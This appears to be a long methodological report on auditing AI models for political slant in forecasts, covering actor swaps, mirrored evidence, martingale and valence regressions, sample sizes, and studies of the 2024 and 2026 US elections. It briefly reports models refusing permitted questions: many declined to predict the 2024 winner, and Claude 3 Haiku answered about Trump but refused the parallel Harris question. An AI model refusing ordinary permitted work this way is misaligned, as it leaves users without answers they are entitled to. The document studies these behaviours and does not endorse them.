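Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from real inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, while a larger share of Gemini's persisted. An auditor needs to do the same check before treating a gap between two answers as slant. Within every model, more inconsistent answers tended to be further from the truth (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so inconsistency is a warning that an estimate may be wrong,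 though it doesn't show in which direction.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Zhu and Griffiths illustrate with a fair coin. Someone who gives heads 60% and tails 40% is coherent but wrong. Coherence can even spread a slant from one estimate to another. Suppose a tax bill has an 80% chance of passing if Party A wins the election and a 10% chance if it loses. If A's true chance of winning is 45%, the bill's chance of passing is 41.5%. A model that has both conditional probabilities right but gives A a 60% chance of winning will, if it combines the numbers correctly, put the bill at 52%. The 15-point slant on the election produces a 10.5-point slant on the bill, and the estimates still pass every consistency check.

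### Actor swaps

In an actor swap, the evaluator asks a model the same question twice, changing only the party, politician or country named. Unlike an inverted pair, this test can show which side the model's estimates favour, because the two versions name different sides.

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used real motions from three parliaments: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and told models to vote for or against each motion. Then they repeated the test, attributing every motion to each party in turn, whoever had really proposed it. Their Entity Bias Index for party x is:

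EBI(x) = average of [R(x, i) − R(–, i)] × 100%

R(x, i) is 1 if the model votes for motion i when the prompt names party x, and 0 if it votes against. R(–, i) is its vote when the prompt names no party. A model that supports 60% of motions without a party name and 48% of the same motions when they come from a conservative party has an index of −12% for that party.

The clearest pattern was lower support for motions attributed to conservative and far-right parties, such as the PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed it strongly in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and depended more on the model. All the models are now old, and some are very small, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

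Some models reacted to any party name. Llama 2 became more supportive of motions from every Spanish party, and Mistral's 7B model became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian one. Comparing two parties with each other removes this effect, because the no-party votes drop out:

EBI(x) − EBI(y) = average of [R(x, i) − R(y, i)] × 100%

A model with an index of +20% for a left-wing party and +8% for a right-wing one has a "positive bias" toward both, but it favours the left-wing party by 12 percentage points.

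The index uses votes, which are a crude substitute for probabilities. If a model votes for a motion whenever its support exceeds 50%, a party name that lowers support from 51% to 49% changes the vote, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% does not. For forecasts, the auditor can replace R with the model's probability and keep the rest of the formula.

### When the name is evidence

With forecasts, a gap between two parties may be justified. Suppose Party A governs, and 80% of government bills pass compared with 15% of opposition bills. A model gives a bill an 85% chance if A proposes it and a 25% chance if B does. The model's gap is 60 points in A's favor, while the historical rates support a gap of 65. Compared with those rates, the model is five points too high for A's bill and ten points too high for B's. The average of these errors is a yes-bias of 7.5 points, and half the difference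 between them is a slant of 2.5 points toward B.

Names can also be evidence in questions that aren't forecasts. A motion to "review asylum policy" probably means something different when a left-wing party proposes it than when a right-wing party does, so a model could reasonably vote differently on the two motions.

Sometimes a model applies that evidence to the wrong question. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the source, giving 192,000 ratings. All four agreed less when the author was described as "a person from China" than as "a person". On international relations, attributing statements to a person from China lowered agreement by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini, compared with giving no source.

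DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when told that "a person" had written it, and 0% when told that "a person from China" had. It explained that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle. Nationality is evidence of what an author is likely to believe, but the statement was the same in both cases. The direction of the effect also varied by topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

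An auditor can make a party's name less informative by stating the same relevant evidence in both versions of a question, such as the poll lead, number of seats and time until the vote. Using invented parties removes more of the information a name carries. For example, the auditor can describe a fictional country in which a party holds 48 of 100 seats and needs three votes from a smaller party to pass a budget, then call the party progressive in one version and conservative in the other. The model has no record of either party to draw on, although it may still reason that conservative parties get such votes more easily. The drawback is that a model may treat an invented party differently from a real one.

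Matched real cases are a useful complement. For example, a test can pair a left-wing government with a two-seat majority in one country with a right-wing government with the same majority in another. If each side governs equally often, averaging over many such pairs removes the advantage of being in office.

Actor swaps miss any slant that is about a policy instead of a name. A model that overestimates how much rent control lowers rents will do so no matter who proposes it, so its answers will pass the test.

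### Mirrored evidence

In another test, the auditor gives a model new evidence that favours one side and, in a separate conversation, equally strong new evidence that favours the other. The two should move the model's estimate equally far in opposite directions, provided the auditor measures the movement correctly.

The right scale is log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen, divided by how probable it is if the event is not. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

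new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

An auditor who measures updates in percentage points can find a slant in a forecaster who updates perfectly. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the log-odds by 1.1, and equally strong opposing evidence, with a ratio of 1/3, lowers them by 1.1. These two changes are equal in percentage points only when the starting estimate is 50%. From 80%, the first raises the estimate 12 points to 92%, and the second lowers it 23 points to 57%.

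*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) applied a design of this kind to patients' predicted risk of needing ventilation. Signs of deterioration moved the models' estimates more than matched signs of improvement did, by 4.8 points for subtle evidence, 12.1 for moderate and 19.7 for strong. The gap remained for moderate and strong evidence after a correction for how much room each estimate had to move.

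That makes a simple floor or ceiling effect unlikely, but correcting for the room left to move can also mislead. If an auditor divides each move by the distance to 0 or 100%, the flawless forecaster at 80% moves 62% of the way to 100% on evidence for the event, but only 29% of the way to 0% on equally strong evidence against it. The forecaster would therefore seem to overreact to evidence for the event. Measuring moves in log-odds avoids both mistakes.

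A political version could start from an invented race that is tied at 50%. One conversation adds a poll of 1,000 voters with Party A four points ahead, and another adds the same poll with Party B four points ahead. If the model raises A's chance to 70% in the first and lowers it to 40% in the second, the log-odds have moved by +0.85 and −0.41, so the poll favoring A shifted the estimate about twice as much as the poll favoring B. A model that responded equally to both polls and gave A 70% in the first conversation would give A 30% in the second.

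The hard part is making the evidence on each side equally strong. If every earlier poll had A four points ahead, another poll like that would add little, while one with B four points ahead would be very surprising. Cho and Koshiyama found that adding one encouraging sentence to a scenario raised estimates by 13–15 points, while adding one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7–10. The difference may reflect optimism, or the encouraging sentences may have been stronger evidence, because nobody had checked whether a founder's ten years of industry experience is as strong a sign as another founder's lack of any startup experience.

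Doubts about the source can also produce unequal reactions. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that someone who doesn't fully trust balanced evidence may read it as favouring one side. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pollster is honest and names the eventual winner 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it works for Party A and always reports A ahead. A poll with A ahead then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 in A's favour, while one with B ahead has a ratio of 9 in B's. A model that reacts much more strongly to the second poll is reasoning well. The auditor should attribute the evidence to a source with no apparent stake in the result, or swap the source's allegiance as well as its findings.

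The test also needs as many questions that start with A ahead as with B ahead. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise conclusions, nearly all the models resisted evidence against their existing beliefs. GPT-5.1 correctly changed a "yes" to a "no" only 3.5% of the time. If A starts ahead on every question, this resistance will look like a slant toward A. Balancing the questions cancels out the effect. A model that reacts too weakly to all evidence, as every model did in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), will show no slant from this if the reaction is equally weak in both directions.

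Individual answers can be erratic, so the auditor needs many pairs. When Cho and Koshiyama gave five models graded evidence in English, between 28% and 33% of comparisons went the wrong way. Even a large test of this kind measures only how a model's probabilities change, so a model that starts 15 points too high for A will still pass if it responds correctly to everything it reads.

### Predictable updating

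If a forecaster says 60% today but expects to say 70% tomorrow, it should say 70% now. In general, the average of a rational forecaster's future estimates equals its current one. Statisticians call this the martingale property. An auditor can test for it before the outcome is known by checking whether current estimates predict later changes.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this for models' written reasoning. They treated the estimate at the start of a piece of reasoning as the prior and the later one as the posterior, then fitted a line across many questions:

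change in estimate = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

The Martingale Score is β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so reasoning reinforces the model's initial belief. The researchers call this entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. Each model ran with three different prompts. When a model reasoned alone, step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper acceptance and 0.103 on opinions. A score of 0.037 means that an estimate of 80% gains about 2.2 points relative to an estimate of 20% in a single step of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely reduced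 the average score. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

The researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning and judge how strongly each step supported a "yes". On a small sample, its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72. Random misreadings would tend to push the score below zero, so they can't explain the positive results, but consistent misreadings could. For example, if models open with cautious language and end with a firm conclusion, GPT-4o may record a change of belief when only the tone has changed.

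Even a real change away from 50% can be an improvement. A model that moves from 60% to 70% when its information supports 70%, and from 40% to 30% when its information supports 30%, becomes more accurate but also gets a very high Martingale Score. He et al. argue that the effect they found is harmful, because combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. At a score of around 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. They found no such link for predictions of paper acceptance, and they had not yet studied in depth models trained specifically to reason.

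Economists use a related test, which *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains. On average, a rational forecaster's estimates should move only as much as its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the estimate. An estimate that goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50% has a movement of 0.18 but no reduction in uncertainty. If this happens often, the forecaster is overreacting. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) also shows how to test a series of forecasts using only its revisions.

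None of these statistics shows which side a model favours. A model that becomes equally entrenched in favour of both parties gets a positive Martingale Score without any slant, and a model that starts out slanted and never revises its probabilities scores zero.

Adding valence would turn the method into a test for slant. This is an extension that He and colleagues did not try:

change in estimate = β₀ + β₁ × prior + β₂ × valence + error

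The auditor knows a question's valence before the reasoning starts, so for a rational forecaster it should not predict the change, and β₂ should be zero. A positive β₂ means that the model drifts toward A as it reasons. An invented example shows the difference:

| Question | Valence | Prior | Posterior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins the capital | +1 | 70% | 77% | +7 |
| A's budget passes | +1 | 30% | 33% | +3 |
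| B wins the north | −1 | 70% | 67% | −3 |
| An A minister resigns | −1 | 30% | 23% | −7 |

The average change is zero, and the Martingale Score is 0.1, a sign of mild entrenchment. But every change either helps A or hurts B, and β₂ is five points.

The same regression could compare estimates before and after a web search, which would show whether the sources a model selects shift its estimates toward one side. The test would need data from many separate periods, because one scandal involving Party A's leader would rightly shift estimates toward Party B on dozens of questions at once.

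## Scoring forecasts against what happened

A consistently slanted model can pass any test that only compares its answers with each other. Once questions have resolved, the auditor can estimate the slant directly by comparing the answers with outcomes.

### The valence regression

The auditor subtracts each outcome from its forecast and fits a line across all the questions:

forecast − outcome = a + b × valence + noise

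The intercept a is the yes-bias, and the slope b is the slant toward Party A. If the list has equal numbers of +1 and −1 questions, b is half the difference between the two groups' average errors. The ten forecasts from the invented Model 2 leaned toward Party A, with an average error of +0.16 when "yes" favours A and −0.16 when it favours B. The intercept is therefore zero and the slope is 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.45.

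A regression also works on an unbalanced list, but it needs more questions. If "yes" favours A on 80% of the questions, the auditor needs 56% more questions to measure the slope as precisely as with a balanced list.

Overconfidence needs its own term if one party has more of the favourites. The auditor can add c × (r − 50%), where r is a reference forecast and c measures any tendency to exaggerate the favourite's chances. Using the model's own forecast instead of r would be a mistake, because the slant has already changed that forecast and the extra term could absorb part of the slant.

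### How many questions the test needs

Most of the noise comes from the outcomes, since even a perfect forecaster is far off on individual questions. The square root of the Brier score is the typical error, so a Brier score of 0.18 means the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.42.

Auditors usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a real slant of a given size would produce a statistically significant result in four audits out of five. For a balanced list and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions is:

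n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / b² ≈ 7.85 × Brier score / b²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power.

| Real slant | Questions needed, Brier 0.18 | Questions needed, Brier 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 70 |
| 5 points | 565 | 285 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 1,765 |

Slant is easier to detect in a good forecaster because there is less other error to obscure it. Adding questions with near-certain outcomes, such as elections in safe seats, would lower the Brier score but wouldn't help detect slant, because the model's forecasts on those questions have little room to show it.

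Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI bots had 297 scored questions. Even if all of them had been political and independent of one another, a test of forecasts with a Brier score of 0.18 would have had 80% power only for slants of about seven percentage points or more.

Small tests also overestimate the slants they detect. With 100 questions, a true slant of five points is statistically significant only about a fifth of the time, and only when random error raises the estimate above eight points. Ranking forecasters by accuracy is also unreliable at this scale. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

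### One election, one surprise

These figures assume that the questions are independent, which election questions rarely are. According to *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025), pollsters underestimated the Republican vote in nearly every state in 2016 and again in 2020. A model that relied only on the polls would have leaned toward the Democrats in about a hundred state contests, even if it had no political slant of its own.

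Election forecasters build polling errors shared across states into their models. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) reruns a forecast from two weeks before the 2016 vote, assuming that all the polls were biased toward the Democrats. The estimates of Democratic support in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all fall.

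The design effect measures how much information an auditor loses when errors within an election are correlated. If errors toward the same side have correlation ρ within an election, the questions about it never provide more information than 1/ρ independent questions would, however many the auditor adds. The table assumes 20 questions per election and a Brier score of 0.18.

| Correlation within an election | What 20 questions are worth | Elections needed to find a 5-point slant |
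|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 297 |

The auditor can check for slant without knowing ρ by reversing every valence code within a set of elections, recalculating the slope, and repeating this for every possible set. If the model has no slant, the real slope should be typical of the slopes this produces. With five elections there are only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. No result from five elections can therefore reach the 5% level, even with a thousand questions about each.

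Repeating a forecast every day adds even less. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that FiftyPlusOne's statistical model beat Kalshi on control of both chambers of Congress on all 95 days from 1 August. All 95 comparisons depend on the same election. Democrats won both chambers, so whichever source gave them the higher probability on a given day was bound to win that day's comparison.

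### Borrowing a reference forecast

The auditor can avoid most of the outcome noise by replacing the outcome with a reference forecast:

forecast − reference = a + b × valence + noise

If the gaps between the model and the reference have a standard deviation of 0.10, finding a three-point slant takes about 90 independent questions instead of 1,570, and a five-point slant takes about 30. The auditor also doesn't have to wait for the outcomes.

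The slope now measures the model's slant minus the reference's. If the model and the market both lean toward A by three points, the test finds no slant. Plausible references can differ by as much as the slant an auditor hopes to detect. Morris reports that from late May to election day in 2026, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats an average 57% chance of winning the Senate, while Polymarket averaged 52% and Kalshi 51%. On the eve of the vote, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the Democrat an 85% chance in Ohio and 84% in Michigan, while Polymarket gave 74% and 75%. A model that copied the superforecasters in those two states would have appeared to lean toward the Democrats by an average of ten points against the market.

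Measuring the reference's slant requires as many outcomes as before. But the auditor only has to do it once for all models, and forecasting platforms have long records. A study of about one million resolved questions, described in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, found the platforms generally calibrated but systematically biased in some consequential areas.

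The reference must also be independent of the model, so the model shouldn't see market prices before it answers. Models can also influence the reference if people on a forecasting platform consult them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move toward what the models would later say, but people moving toward the truth could explain this. The remaining effect was not significant (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it doesn't settle whether the models influenced the crowd.

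### What 568 questions revealed

The same paper's main study resembles the valence regression in design. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes/no questions that had resolved on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025, and subtracted the actual outcome from each forecast.

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
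| Average signed error | +11.8 points | +7.1 points | +14.0 points | – |

On average, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by more than chance would explain if the questions were independent. Hedging may account for part of this. If fewer than half of the events happened, a model that pulled its answers toward 50% would also overestimate it on average.

The study provides no evidence about political direction, because nobody coded which side a "yes" would favour. It had 568 questions, which is almost exactly the number of political questions an auditor would need to find a five-point slant, but not all of them were political.

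Spiro also reports the error by topic, averaged over the three models:

| Topic | Questions | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24 | +24.9 points |
| Society | 46 | +16.7 points |
| Health | 40 | +12.1 points |
| Economics | 31 | +7.9 points |
| Geopolitics | 109 | +7.4 points |

The 17.5-point gap between technology and geopolitics falls just short of statistical significance, assuming errors of the usual size. Differences of this size are still a reason to balance valence within each topic.

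The models' errors were also strongly correlated, at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs, with an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster, equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The standard formula gives a lower figure, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2.

Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two models that always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors. If two unbiased models each have a Brier score of 0.18, with 0.14 from unavoidable uncertainty and 0.04 from independent mistakes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.14/0.18 = 0.78, about what Spiro found.

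However, the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on these questions, so a well-informed forecaster faced less uncertainty than that example assumes. Shared surprises could then explain a correlation of only about 0.48. The models probably had something else in common, which could be a bias or the same missing information. Correlating the models' differences from the crowd's forecast, instead of from the outcome, would remove the surprises and give a clearer answer.

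Leaked outcomes are a further problem. All three models were both correct and more than 95% confident on 27% of the questions, which Spiro flagged as probably leaked. Excluding these questions raised the Brier scores to between 0.21 and 0.25. But the filter removes easy questions as well as leaked ones, so it makes the models look worse than they were. Spiro argues that leakage makes the bias estimates conservative, but for a yes-bias this holds only if outcomes leaked equally often for events that happened and events that didn't.

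The models are also old. They were much less accurate than the crowd, while the best AI systems of 2026 match superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Smaller errors would make a slant easier to detect, but Spiro's figures can't show whether one remains in the newer systems.

### Models in the 2024 US election

Researchers have looked for political slant in election predictions, but mostly in estimates of opinion or vote share. These differ from the chance of winning, since a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

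*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred predictions from their answers to questions about exit polls. They asked how all voters would answer a poll question, then how Trump's, Harris's and Biden's voters would.

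Here is a simplified case with two candidates and invented numbers. A model forecasts that 60% of Trump's voters, 35% of Harris's voters and 45% of all voters will call crime a major factor in their vote. Together, these forecasts imply that 40% of the electorate will vote for Trump, because 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 35 = 45.

GPT-4o's answers about education, immigration and climate change implied an electorate closer to Harris's voters, while its answers about the federal government and Harris herself implied one closer to Trump's. The direction of slant an auditor found would therefore have depended on which questions they used. For some questions, no mix of the candidates' supporters could produce GPT-4o's overall estimate. For example, its estimate of the share of all voters who think the next generation will have a better life was lower than its estimate for any candidate's supporters.

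*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, which uses the same dataset, reports a clearer tilt. All nine model set-ups overestimated Harris's favourability, with a median estimate of about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls. Internet access did not consistently improve the estimates. Individual answers could still go the other way. On 23 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet expected 42% of voters to view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably.

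The models' figures for Trump were lower than those in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls and higher than those in the Ipsos, ABC and CNN polls. Claude 3 Haiku answered the question about Trump but refused the one about Harris.

This is the best evidence of a pro-Democratic tilt in the 2024 predictions, but it concerns two candidates in one election. Querying nine similar set-ups every day makes the estimate for Harris more precise, but it doesn't show whether the models would have overrated another Democrat.

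A simulated election can call most states correctly and still lean toward one party, because a five-point lean doesn't change the call in a state that one party wins by twenty points. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the 2024 result with about 330,000 simulated voters, each choosing between Harris and Trump with the names in both orders. The best-known figure from such a simulation is the number of states called correctly, and SII-Decision-27B got 47 of 51, counting Washington, DC. But its errors in vote share were about twice as large as those of an earlier method that got 46, and the paper reports a partisan lean.

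An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models reproduced the votes of real survey respondents in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. Claude's overall error never exceeded 3.1 points, but its errors for large groups of voters reached 10.8. Running the model five times per voter instead of once didn't reduce the worst errors among racial and ethnic groups. A single slope for slant can hide errors in the same way. A model could lean left on the economy and right on crime and still have a slope of zero, so the auditor should also fit a separate slope for each topic. However, the auditor needs the full 565 questions on a topic to find a five-point slant within it.

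In simulations of South Korea's 2020 and 2024 general elections, four models appeared to lean conservative. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) attributes this mainly to the models understating regional differences. They underestimated the Democratic winner by about 30 points in the Democratic stronghold of South Jeolla, and the conservative winner by 25 to 28 points in the conservative stronghold of Daegu. That pattern looks more like a failure to recognise strongholds than a preference for one party. The paper also says the national result looks conservative because the conservative Gyeongsang region has more voters than Jeolla, but underestimating conservatives in the larger region would instead push the national total toward the Democrats.

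### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms would have been a good test for current AI models, but no published study appears to have scored their probabilities race by race and party by party. The existing scores are for people, markets and statistical models. For the Senate, Morris reports Brier scores of 0.032 for Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, 0.043 for FiftyPlusOne, 0.056 for Polymarket and 0.060 for Kalshi.

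In Opper's *What is the most likely outcome of the 2026 U.S. midterm elections?*, six AI models debated the question and all settled on a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. They were wrong about the Senate. Their agreement counts for less than it would from six independent forecasts, because the models read each other's arguments, and Gemini 3.5 Flash revised its answer after reading Claude Fable 5's.

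Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, compared chatbots with and without current evidence two weeks before the vote. When told to consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own model, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. This suggests that those six predictions came more from missing information than from a slant toward Republicans. The test was informal, and the chatbots named winners instead of giving probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a 51% favourite from a 95% favourite.

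Academic forecasters made the same mistake. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) summarises forecasts by political scientists, all of whom expected the Democrats to take the House. Most also expected the Republicans to hold the Senate narrowly. If an auditor had scored these forecasts by party, many would have seemed to lean Republican. When one party beats expectations almost everywhere, an auditor should check whether a model underrated that party more than other forecasters with the same information did.

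Some material for a later study already exists. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, draws its questions from the LLM Election Observatory, which collected models' answers in September 2026. One of the questions is which party would win the Senate. A slant test would need probabilities for many individual races, and the 2026 answers would still be evidence from only one election.

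### Finding bias from patterns of error

The valence regression depends on people to code each question. The IARPA competition winner's proposal is to learn the codes from the errors themselves. In that competition, the data came from about 500 people forecasting 300 geopolitical questions, and the winner found that correcting for political bias was one of the most effective ways to improve accuracy. The formula is:

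error = question's charge × forecaster's bias

A question about rain in Paris has a charge near zero, while one about inflation under a particular president has a large charge because the left and right expect different answers. Matrix factorisation estimates the charges and biases together by finding the values whose products best match the table of errors.

In this invented example, the left-wing Party A is in government. The evidence supports probabilities of 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% for the four events.

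| Question | Left-wing forecaster | Right-wing forecaster | Model X | Model Y | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the capital | 80% | 40% | 70% | 66% | yes |
| Inflation passes 4% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 44% | yes |
| A's budget passes | 50% | 30% | 45% | 43% | no |
| Snow on election day | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | no |

The raw errors mostly reflect surprise. All four forecasters were too low on both events that happened and too high on both that didn't, and a factorisation would pick up this common pattern first. The auditor can remove it by subtracting the average error on each question:

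| Question | Left-wing forecaster | Right-wing forecaster | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the capital | +16 | −24 | +6 | +2 |
| Inflation passes 4% | −16 | +24 | −6 | −2 |
| A's budget passes | +8 | −12 | +3 | +1 |
| Snow on election day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is now a multiple of the first. The charges are 1, −1, 0.5 and 0, and the biases are +16, −24, +6 and +2. Real data would not fit exactly, so the factorisation would give the closest approximation.

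Subtracting the average has a side effect:

(forecast − outcome) − (average forecast − outcome) = forecast − average forecast

The calculation no longer uses the outcomes, so the method can work before any question resolves, but it now measures each forecaster's distance from the panel's average instead of from the truth. In the example, the panel leans toward A by four points, so each forecaster's measured bias toward A is four points too low.

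### Why the panel needs people

The main factor isn't necessarily political, because forecasters also differ in how much they expect the status quo to continue, how strongly they lean toward "yes", and how recent their information is. If half the models on a panel can search the web and half can't, the factor may separate those two groups. Even when the factor is political, the method can't identify which direction is left and which is right, because reversing the sign of every charge and every bias leaves their products unchanged.

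The auditor can solve both problems by including forecasters whose party is known. The factor is probably political if left-wing forecasters' scores cluster at one end and right-wing forecasters' scores at the other, and probably something else if the two groups overlap. The auditor should recruit many people from each side, since any one forecaster may have unusual views. The auditor should also check that the charges match the valence codes that people from both sides assign without seeing the forecasts.

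The human scores also provide a scale. Model X's score of +6 is 30 points from the right-wing forecaster's and 10 from the left-wing forecaster's, so X is three quarters of the way from right to left. Placing zero halfway between the two forecasters gives X a bias of +10 and Y a bias of +6. These values are correct only because the two invented forecasters are equally biased, each by 20 points in opposite directions. If the left-wing forecaster were 30 points off and the right-wing one 10, the midpoint would lean left by 10 points. To find the true zero, the auditor has to compare the panel's average with outcomes, which again takes hundreds of questions.

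A panel of similar models can't be used to detect a lean they all share. Without the two people, the average forecast for A keeping the capital is 68%, with Model X two points above it and Model Y two points below. The method would score X as leaning two points left and Y two points right, although both lean left, by 10 and 6 points. Adding more models with the same lean would make this wrong baseline look more reliable without correcting it. The correlated errors in Spiro's study are a reason to take this risk seriously, even though surprises account for some of the correlation.

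### Subtracting the slant

Once the auditor has an estimate of a model's bias, the proposal is to subtract it from the model's other forecasts, including those on unresolved questions:

corrected forecast = forecast − charge × bias

Correcting for Model X's actual bias of 10 points lowers its forecast that A keeps the capital from 70% to 60%, the probability the evidence supports. If we instead use the biases estimated from the models-only panel, X's 70% and Y's 66% both become 68%, so the two models agree but are eight points too high.

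A new question has no charge until several forecasters have answered it or people have coded its valence. Subtracting the bias in percentage points also fails near the ends of the scale. For example, subtracting 10 points from a forecast of 4% gives −6%. Estimating and subtracting the bias in log-odds avoids impossible values.

Correction can also make forecasts worse if the estimate of the slant is too noisy. An uncorrected slant of b adds b² to the expected Brier score. Subtracting an estimate with a standard error of s removes that penalty but adds s², so the correction helps on average only if s is smaller than b. With a Brier score of 0.18 and 100 independent questions, s is about 4.2 percentage points. Correcting a three-point slant would then replace a penalty of 0.0009 with one of 0.0018. The auditor would need more than 200 questions for correcting a slant of that size to improve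 the forecasts on average.

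## Testing judgments about the effects of policies

Unlike the winner of an election, the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment can't be observed directly, because nobody knows what employment would have been without it. Economists estimate such effects by comparing people or places that a policy reached with similar ones that it didn't. An auditor can ask a model to predict the published results of these studies, compare its predictions with the results, and see which side its errors favour.

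### Twenty models and 1,056 contested findings

Lee and colleagues ran such a test in 2026, using an answer key from *EconCausal*, an earlier benchmark (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025). *EconCausal* used GPT-5 mini to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and one of four results: the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect, or had mixed effects. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved 87% of the findings that survived the final filter, so more than one entry in ten may be faulty.

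The 2026 study used the 1,056 findings that a majority of four AI models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) labelled as ones on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. The models' input left out the results but included each paper's title, which sometimes reveals the result.

The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of the 1,056 cases and the free-market expectation in 371. In the other 178 it matched neither. Twenty models then read each cause, outcome and setting and predicted the result. On average they scored as follows:

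| | 13 closed models | 7 open models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on uncontested findings | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| Accuracy on all 1,056 contested findings | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Accuracy on the 507 interventionist findings | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy on the 371 free-market findings | 64.1% | 51.9% |
| Accuracy gap | +8.5 points | +14.2 points |
| Directional error score | +2.3 | +7.3 |

The closed models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the open ones, whose weights anyone can download, from Meta and Alibaba. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on interventionist findings minus its accuracy on free-market ones. The directional error score looks only at wrong answers on the 878 findings that matched one side:

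score = 100 × (errors that favour intervention − errors that favour free markets) / all errors

A model that makes 100 errors scores +10 if it picks the result interventionists expect in 50 of them, the result free-marketeers expect in 40, and neither in 10.

The accuracy gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. The three exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−3.3 points), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.9) and Gemini 3 Flash (−0.4). The directional error score was positive for 15 models, and highest for Qwen 3-8B (+16.9), Grok 3-mini (+14.5) and Llama 3.3-70B (+12.5). The paper concludes that models are less reliable when the evidence favours free markets, and that their errors lean toward intervention.

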